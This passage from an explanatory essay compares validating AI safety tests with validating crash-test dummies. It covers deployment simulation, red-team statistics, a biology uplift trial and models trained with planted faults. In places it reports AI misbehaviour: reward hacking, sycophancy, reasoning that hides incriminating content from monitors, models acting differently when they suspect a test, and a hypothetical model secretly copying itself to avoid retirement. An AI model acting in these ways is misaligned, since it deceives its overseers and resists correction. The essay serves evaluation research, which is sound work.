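OpenAI has used the method for each major release since GPT-5.4. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called it experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that by July, the typical error in the simulated environment was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misbehaviour. OpenAI measured this by replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself, a check it can run before releasing a new model.

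A low error in that check doesn't show that the forecasts for a new model are right. OpenAI could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the outcomes because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. GPT-5.4 appears to be the only release for which it has published a full set of blinded forecasts and the results.

OpenAI's own use of GPT-5.6 Sol as a coding agent provides some evidence that these forecasts can be accurate. The simulation predicted that the model would take seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI observed an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' sessions. The GPT-5.6 simulation showed no calculator hacking in ChatGPT conversations, but that result needs checking against real use because of the error with GPT-5.4.

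Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have replicated the method. Nubank, a digital bank, also tests its customer-service agents in simulation before release, but its aim is to catch faults such as failed tool calls. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes running batches of 100 simulated sessions in under ten minutes. Tools that would change anything return made-up responses, so the tests don't cover the bank's underlying systems. Nubank uses the results to choose which versions to try on customers, then uses live evaluation to decide what to release.

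### Failures the forecast can miss

The ChatGPT sample leaves out many conversations, including those of users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software. People may prefer a Temporary Chat for sensitive questions, so the sample could underrepresent some of the riskiest conversations. Comparing forecasts with real use can't reveal this problem, because the researchers exclude the same conversations from both.

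The graders create a similar blind spot. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, a forecast of 10 per 100,000 will match the measured rate even though the true rate is 20. Some failures, such as a model concealing its uncertainty, are also hard to detect without the model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which could make future forecasts too low.

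Old conversations also can't include uses that a new model makes possible. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model built for long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that existing pre-release tests had missed.

The simulation generates only one new reply per conversation, so it can catch a failure late in a long conversation but not one that develops as the new model and the user influence each other. This might matter most for flattery and emotional dependence. The forecast for emotional reliance was poor, predicting a slight fall when the rate actually rose 2.5-fold. The missing turns may not explain that error, because the researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns in preliminary experiments.

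The method might have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, since the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations. But the 20 kinds of failure don't include sycophancy in general, so OpenAI would have needed the audit to notice the problem.

### Failures too rare to appear

Even a perfect simulation can miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance that a random sample of one million contains no example is:

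(1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 = 0.905

Suppose a model fails in one of every 10 million conversations. A developer who replays one million conversations would miss the failure about 90% of the time, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one in advance, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations.

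OpenAI says its experiments can't be expected to measure failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of failure takes more examples than measuring a known one. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations after release and found no new kind of failure. They conclude that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies. A failure that common would appear about 20 times in the sample, and they assumed they would notice anything that appeared at least ten times. Their main evidence that the audit works is that they used it to find calculator hacking, which was fairly common in GPT-5.1.

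Developers can search for rare failures more efficiently by replaying more of the conversations in which they expect trouble, then correcting for the uneven sample. Suppose all the failures in the example above occur in a risky 1% of conversations. The failure rate within that group is one in 100,000, so a million replays from it would produce about ten failures. But the extra replays won't help if the failures occur in conversations that look harmless, or in a use that didn't exist when the developer collected the sample. OpenAI therefore continues to use deliberately difficult tests and to have people try to make its models fail.

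## How AI test environments could be validated the way dummies are

When OpenAI compares a forecast with real conversations after a release, it takes one of the steps that engineers take to validate a crash-test dummy. Several others come first. Before a dummy can enter federal rules, NHTSA requires drawings that fix its dimensions and mass, instructions for assembling it, and tests showing that it responds accurately and repeatably. AI developers have no agreed procedure of this kind, but researchers have tried most of the steps separately:

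| Step | For a dummy | For an AI test | Who has tried it with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a reference | Donated human bodies | People doing the same tasks, or records of real use | Zhou and colleagues; OpenAI |
| Run matched tests | The same blow to a body and a dummy | The same agent and tasks with a real and a simulated user | Seshadri and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
| Measure the human spread | Differences among the bodies | Differences among users | Zhou and colleagues, for groups of people |
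| Score the proxy | BioRank | The gap between proxy and people, divided by the human spread | The developers of MirrorBench, for vocabulary |
| Build a family of proxies | Dummies of different sizes | Simulators for different users and conditions | Seshadri and colleagues, with mixed results |
| Check that laboratories agree | The same design of dummy in several laboratories | The same test of the same model in several organisations | Neither of the two τ-bench teams |
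| Link scores to harm | Injury criteria | Trials of what people do with the AI | Researchers who ran a laboratory trial with novices |
| Compare with field data, then repeat | Crash records | Records of real use | OpenAI |

The order of these steps matters because nobody can score a simulated customer without knowing how much real customers differ from one another, and linking scores to harm is of little use if two laboratories get different scores for the same model.

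### Choosing a reference and matching the test

An AI tester can compare a simulated user with recruited people or with records of real use. Recruiting people lets the tester control the task. Zhou and colleagues gave people the same customer-service tasks as their simulators, but those people were pursuing assigned goals. The users in the conversations that OpenAI replays for deployment simulation had their own goals, but a tester can't have someone else attempt the same task later. Ideally, a developer would use both methods and check whether the recruited people behave like real customers.

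In a matched test, only the proxy changes. Both groups of researchers who put people into τ-bench, the customer-service test, kept the agent, the tasks and the scoring the same. They also needed to repeat the tasks, because one conversation can go wrong by chance. Zhou and colleagues collected three conversations per task, and NHTSA similarly ran each of its 23 biofidelity tests of a small female THOR prototype three times.

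Many AI safety tests have no such match with real use. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In one invented example, the model reads that its company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then answers whether it would. An agent in the same position would have to notice an email about a software update among messages about lunch and a fire-safety policy. It could also act through a computer instead of only choosing between two answers.

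Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that a model's questionnaire answers are unlikely to represent what an agent would do, but they accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open. Researchers could help settle it by giving the same model both the questionnaire and a realistic version of each situation, then checking whether its answers predict its actions.

### How much people differ from one another

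Simulated customers in Seshadri and colleagues' study used polite words in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people. Whether that gap is large depends on how much people vary. The simulator's rate would be within the normal human range if some people were polite in 5% of turns and others in 60%, but not if nearly everyone were close to 20%.

Zhou and colleagues measured the variation between groups of people by recruiting three separate groups for the same tasks. The groups' scores against one another on the User-Sim Index had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The best simulator scored 16.7 points lower than people did, about 15 times that standard deviation.

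A BioRank score instead uses the spread among individual bodies, which is wider than the spread among group averages, so the standard is easier to meet. This suits a dummy, which represents one person at a time. It is less suited to a batch of simulated customers, because the batch represents a whole population and a modest shift in its average can change the failure rate even if each simulated customer is believable.

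For the same reason, a tester should check whether simulated users vary as much as real people do. The simulated patients in the Oxford health trial varied less. Even a simulator that matches the human average could give a poor estimate of how often a chatbot fails unusual patients.

### A worked score

Seshadri and colleagues also counted questions. The last column below is invented, because their paper gives averages for groups and not the spread among individuals:

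| Behaviour | Simulated customers | People | Gap | Human standard deviation (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with polite words | 39.2% | 19.9% | 19.3 points | 5 points |
| Turns with a question | 18.8% | 9.8% | 9.0 points | 4 points |

The BioRank formula, applied to two behaviours in place of moments in a crash, gives:

√[(19.3² + 9.0²) ÷ (5² + 4²)] = √(453.5 ÷ 41) = 3.3

On the scale that Lee and colleagues use for dummies, a score above 3 is poor. The simulated customer is about as far from real customers as the small female Hybrid III's abdomen is from a human one (3.36). Politeness accounts for most of the difference, scoring 3.9 by itself, while questions score 2.3, which is marginal. Rhule and colleagues average the scores of separate dummy measurements instead of pooling the measurements. Doing the same here would give 3.1, which is still poor.

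The verdict depends heavily on the invented human spreads. If they were two-thirds larger, at 8.3 and 6.7 points, the score would fall to 2.0, the limit for a good dummy. Published averages for nine groups defined by age, dialect and country suggest how much real people might vary. Politeness ranged from 15.6% to 24.0% of turns and questions from 4.3% to 14.5%. Using the standard deviations of those averages, 2.5 and 2.8 points, would raise the score to 5.6. But individuals must vary more than group averages do, perhaps much more, so the simulator could turn out to be poor or quite acceptable. The researchers could calculate the individual spread from the conversations they already have.

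Dummy engineers once relied on an assumed spread too. According to Lee and colleagues, the response corridor for the Hybrid III's head derives from 1971 cadaver tests in which peak acceleration averaged 250 g. Three years later, other researchers made a corridor by allowing 10% on either side of that average. NHTSA's ranking system now accepts only corridors that extend one standard deviation from the mean.

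A good score would also be of limited use if the behaviour it measures doesn't affect the agent. Seshadri and colleagues tested this by telling the simulator to be polite at most once or twice per conversation. The agent's success rate fell from 50.0% to 46.7%, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level of difficulty. Some would have moved anyway, because each task's level depends on only five runs. Still, the experiment suggests that developers could choose what to score by changing one behaviour at a time and concentrating on those that affect the result.

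### Different users and different laboratories

Telling the simulator to be less polite had opposite effects on different groups. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and by 6.2 for Indian participants, but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. No single level of politeness suited every group, just as no single dummy can represent both a child and a large man.

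A developer could build a family of simulators, but each would need its own human reference data. Telling a simulator that it lived in Nairobi made its predictions for Kenyan participants worse. Such an instruction is rather like scaling a male dummy down to the size of a small woman. Tests also need to cover a range of conditions, such as long conversations and tools that return errors, and the developer has to collect matching human data for each.

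Different laboratories should then get the same result. NHTSA sponsored a crash test of a 2020 Hyundai Santa Fe to help establish whether the WorldSID-50M, a side-impact dummy representing an average man, is durable and gives readings that are repeatable and consistent between copies. The two τ-bench studies can't provide this kind of check because the researchers used different agents, tasks and participants.

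A proper check would have several organisations run the same model with the same simulator, instructions and grader. They would probably find differences in software that nobody had thought important. OpenAI runs ChatGPT, yet its own researchers suspect such a difference caused their worst forecast for GPT-5.4. An outside laboratory would find it harder to reproduce the product exactly.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

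Even a lifelike dummy needs injury criteria to relate its readings to a driver's risk of injury. NHTSA dealt with these criteria separately from the dummy's qualification and durability in its 2023 proposal on the average male THOR. The AI equivalent is evidence of how test scores relate to what happens when people use the system. Biology is one of the few areas where researchers have gathered such evidence by experiment.

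AI companies and governments fear that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In early 2025, models began to beat experts on written biology tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But answering questions isn't the same as doing laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study, reserved the term "real uplift" for AI that makes a novice competent at a complex technical task.

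*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff judging the samples didn't know who had used AI.

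Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. They were biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the forecasts:

| Completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
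|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the result does not show that AI was useless.

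Other measures in the trial favoured AI slightly. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, with a larger share of people reaching each one. Hong and colleagues combined data from all the tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate deserves less weight than the main result.

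### Why the biology benchmarks overstated the danger

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on on-screen biology tasks, using models from about the same time, and found much more alarming results. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (range 2.63 to 6.87) as those with only the internet. They also beat experts who had no AI on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison.

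The highest plausible figure from the laboratory is slightly below the lowest plausible figure from the on-screen test. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the on-screen figure measures correct answers, the laboratory figure measures finished work, and the participants differed. But anyone who used the on-screen result to estimate how much AI helped novices in a laboratory in mid-2025 would have greatly overestimated that help.

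Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks hide the difficulties beginners face because experts write the questions in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants with AI ordered materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones, because the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching. Zhang and colleagues found a similar loss even without a laboratory. Models working alone often outscored novices using them, as in the Oxford health trial.

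A test that overstates danger may lead a developer to delay a useful model or block legitimate scientists' questions. But the trial could also understate the danger, according to a METR post by one of its authors. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture of their work. The models are also well over a year old.

The trial was itself a proxy, because the researchers simplified some of the work and supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

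None of this gives the chance of an actual outbreak, so Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. If a future trial found that 5% of people succeeded without AI and 25% with it, the median forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. These forecasts turn a trial result into a risk, much as an injury curve does with a dummy's reading, but they are based on opinion, while engineers fit injury curves to actual broken bones. In the first survey, the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

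### Revalidating as models and users change

Crash-dummy engineers can use the same human data for decades. Lee and colleagues took the THOR-05F's dimensions from a study published in 1983, and in 2008 small American women were still within 3 mm and 3 kg of those figures. Language models and their users change much faster. METR counts four new leading models released during the novice trial.

METR proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether quick benchmarks still predict what people can do. Developers would use the benchmarks for every model released in between. This is the best answer to the fair objection that any validation of an AI test will be out of date before anyone can use it. The novice trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR gives for LAB-Bench, a well-known biology benchmark. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than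 cost, since the trial took a team of four more than a year.

Some results also hold when the agent's model changes. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their GPT-5.2 agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the simulators ranked in largely the same order for realism. A developer may therefore not need new human data for every agent, though a new kind of product or customer would be a good reason to collect it.

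Field data can reveal when a validation no longer holds. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the same graders assess replies before and after the release, so a growing gap between the two sets of results would suggest that the simulation no longer matches real use. But this only helps if the developer can act on what it learns. METR acknowledges that its plan assumes releases can be reversed. A company can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, so a trial that finishes six months later comes too late for that model.

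### Three conditions for a claim of safety

In safety tests, the model often never does the harmful thing being tested for. Kaur (2026) sets three conditions for inferring from this result that a model is safe in use, in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. In red-team tests, testers deliberately try to provoke harm.

*Statistical sufficiency* means running enough tests to detect the harm. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model fails 1% of the time or half as often. A clean result on 520 prompts, the size of the public AdvBench test, favours the lower rate by a factor of:

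(0.995 ÷ 0.99)⁵²⁰ = 13.7

That is strong evidence, but the same clean result barely distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%, where the factor is only 1.3. Similar prompts provide even less evidence. If a test has 25 versions of each prompt and the replies are slightly correlated (0.1), Kaur calculates that its effective size is only about 29% of the number of prompts. The 520 prompts would then give about as much information as 150 independent ones.

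*Distributional validity* means that test inputs are representative of those in use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. Prompts within a set had a similarity score of about 0.18 with one another but less than 0.06 with the real messages. This shows that the sets don't represent ordinary use. They may still represent the attackers their designers had in mind, but no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

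*Structural generalization* means the model avoids the harm itself, not just the wording in the test. A model that refuses a request in English but answers it in code or another language fails this condition. Testers can check this by rewording prompts and trying kinds of attack the developer hasn't seen. IIHS did much the same when it moved the barrier to the passenger's side.

These three conditions are necessary, but a test could meet them all and still mislead. OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking failed despite plenty of real conversations, mainly because of the simulated environment. The conditions also don't cover harms that the grader ignores, such as the flattery in the GPT-4o update. The first problem requires matched tests, and the second requires a link to harm.

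### Models with a known fault

Laboratories check a crash dummy by striking it with a known force and seeing whether its sensors give the right reading. AI testers can similarly check a test by running it on a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. If the test misses that known fault, then finding nothing in other models is weak evidence that they don't have it.

Kaur calls such a model a positive control, a term from laboratory science, and shows why testers also need a sound model for comparison. Suppose one team reports a problem in 90% of faulty models and 10% of sound ones. If it finds no problem in a model, the odds that the model is sound rise by a factor of (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 9. If a second team also reports a problem in 90% of faulty models but in 85% of sound ones, the factor is only 0.15 ÷ 0.1 = 1.5. According to Kaur, AI laboratories routinely build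 models with known faults but almost never publish how often their tests detect them.

Developers can also use a model with a known fault to measure how realistic a test seems. In a new test environment, they could run the model that researchers trained to add type hints only when it thinks a task is a test. Many type hints would suggest that the environment is easy to recognise as a test.

The weakness of this method is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. Researchers choose the fault and usually make it fairly consistent, while a natural one may appear only in rare circumstances. Faults are even harder to find in a model that hides its behaviour when it suspects a test, so detecting an open fault in one model is little evidence that the test would detect a concealed fault in another. Finding the planted fault is therefore only a minimum requirement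 for a test.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with up-to-date methods. Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Evaluations under the code should have "external validity", meaning that test results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. Developers should also test models with tools and supporting software like those the models will have in use.

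These are the right aims, but the code sets no score that a test environment must reach and doesn't require a comparison with real users. Developers can largely decide what is realistic enough. In the United States, Congress has passed no law with such a standard. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks but lets them decide how realistic the tests should be. NHTSA's rules, by contrast, specify a crash-test dummy in detail, including its drawings.

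### Catastrophes, private data and published tests

The most serious objection to copying the dummy method is that some AI harms have never happened. Car crashes injure people every day, so engineers can compare their predictions with the results. Evaluators have no such results for AI-assisted pandemics.

Researchers can test the steps that would have to come before a catastrophe, as Hong and colleagues did. If novices can't complete the laboratory work, one route to disaster is less likely. Skilled testers who search for a dangerous ability can also learn more than they would from a fixed list of prompts. But Kaur calculates that even 100,000 independent tests without a failure can't favour safety by a factor of two if the failure rate in question is below about one in 70,000. For harms that rare, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of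 evidence. Even then, researchers have to use their judgement to estimate how likely a successful laboratory task is to lead to a catastrophe.

Only the developer can see most real conversations, so outsiders can't check whether a test resembles them. Outsiders can instead recruit people, as both τ-bench teams did, or use public collections such as WildChat, which gave less accurate but still useful forecasts of OpenAI's failure rates. Neither helps much with business customers or agents working inside a company. An auditor could compare the private records with the test and publish only the scores, but that requires the developer's consent or a law.

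Finally, developers can train a model on any test they can see. Kaur proposes that independent bodies keep some tests secret and that developers register their methods and pass marks in advance. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and another to evaluate it. For this reason, they kept their own participants' conversations out of training.

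Secret tests become less secret with use, though. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see the prompts when an outsider tests it, and each published score helps developers guess what the test rewards. Carmakers also know the crash test in advance, but the stronger steel they add still protects people in similar crashes, whereas memorising test answers doesn't make a model safer. Testers therefore have to keep replacing their secret tests, and each replacement needs a new comparison with real people before anyone can rely on its scores.
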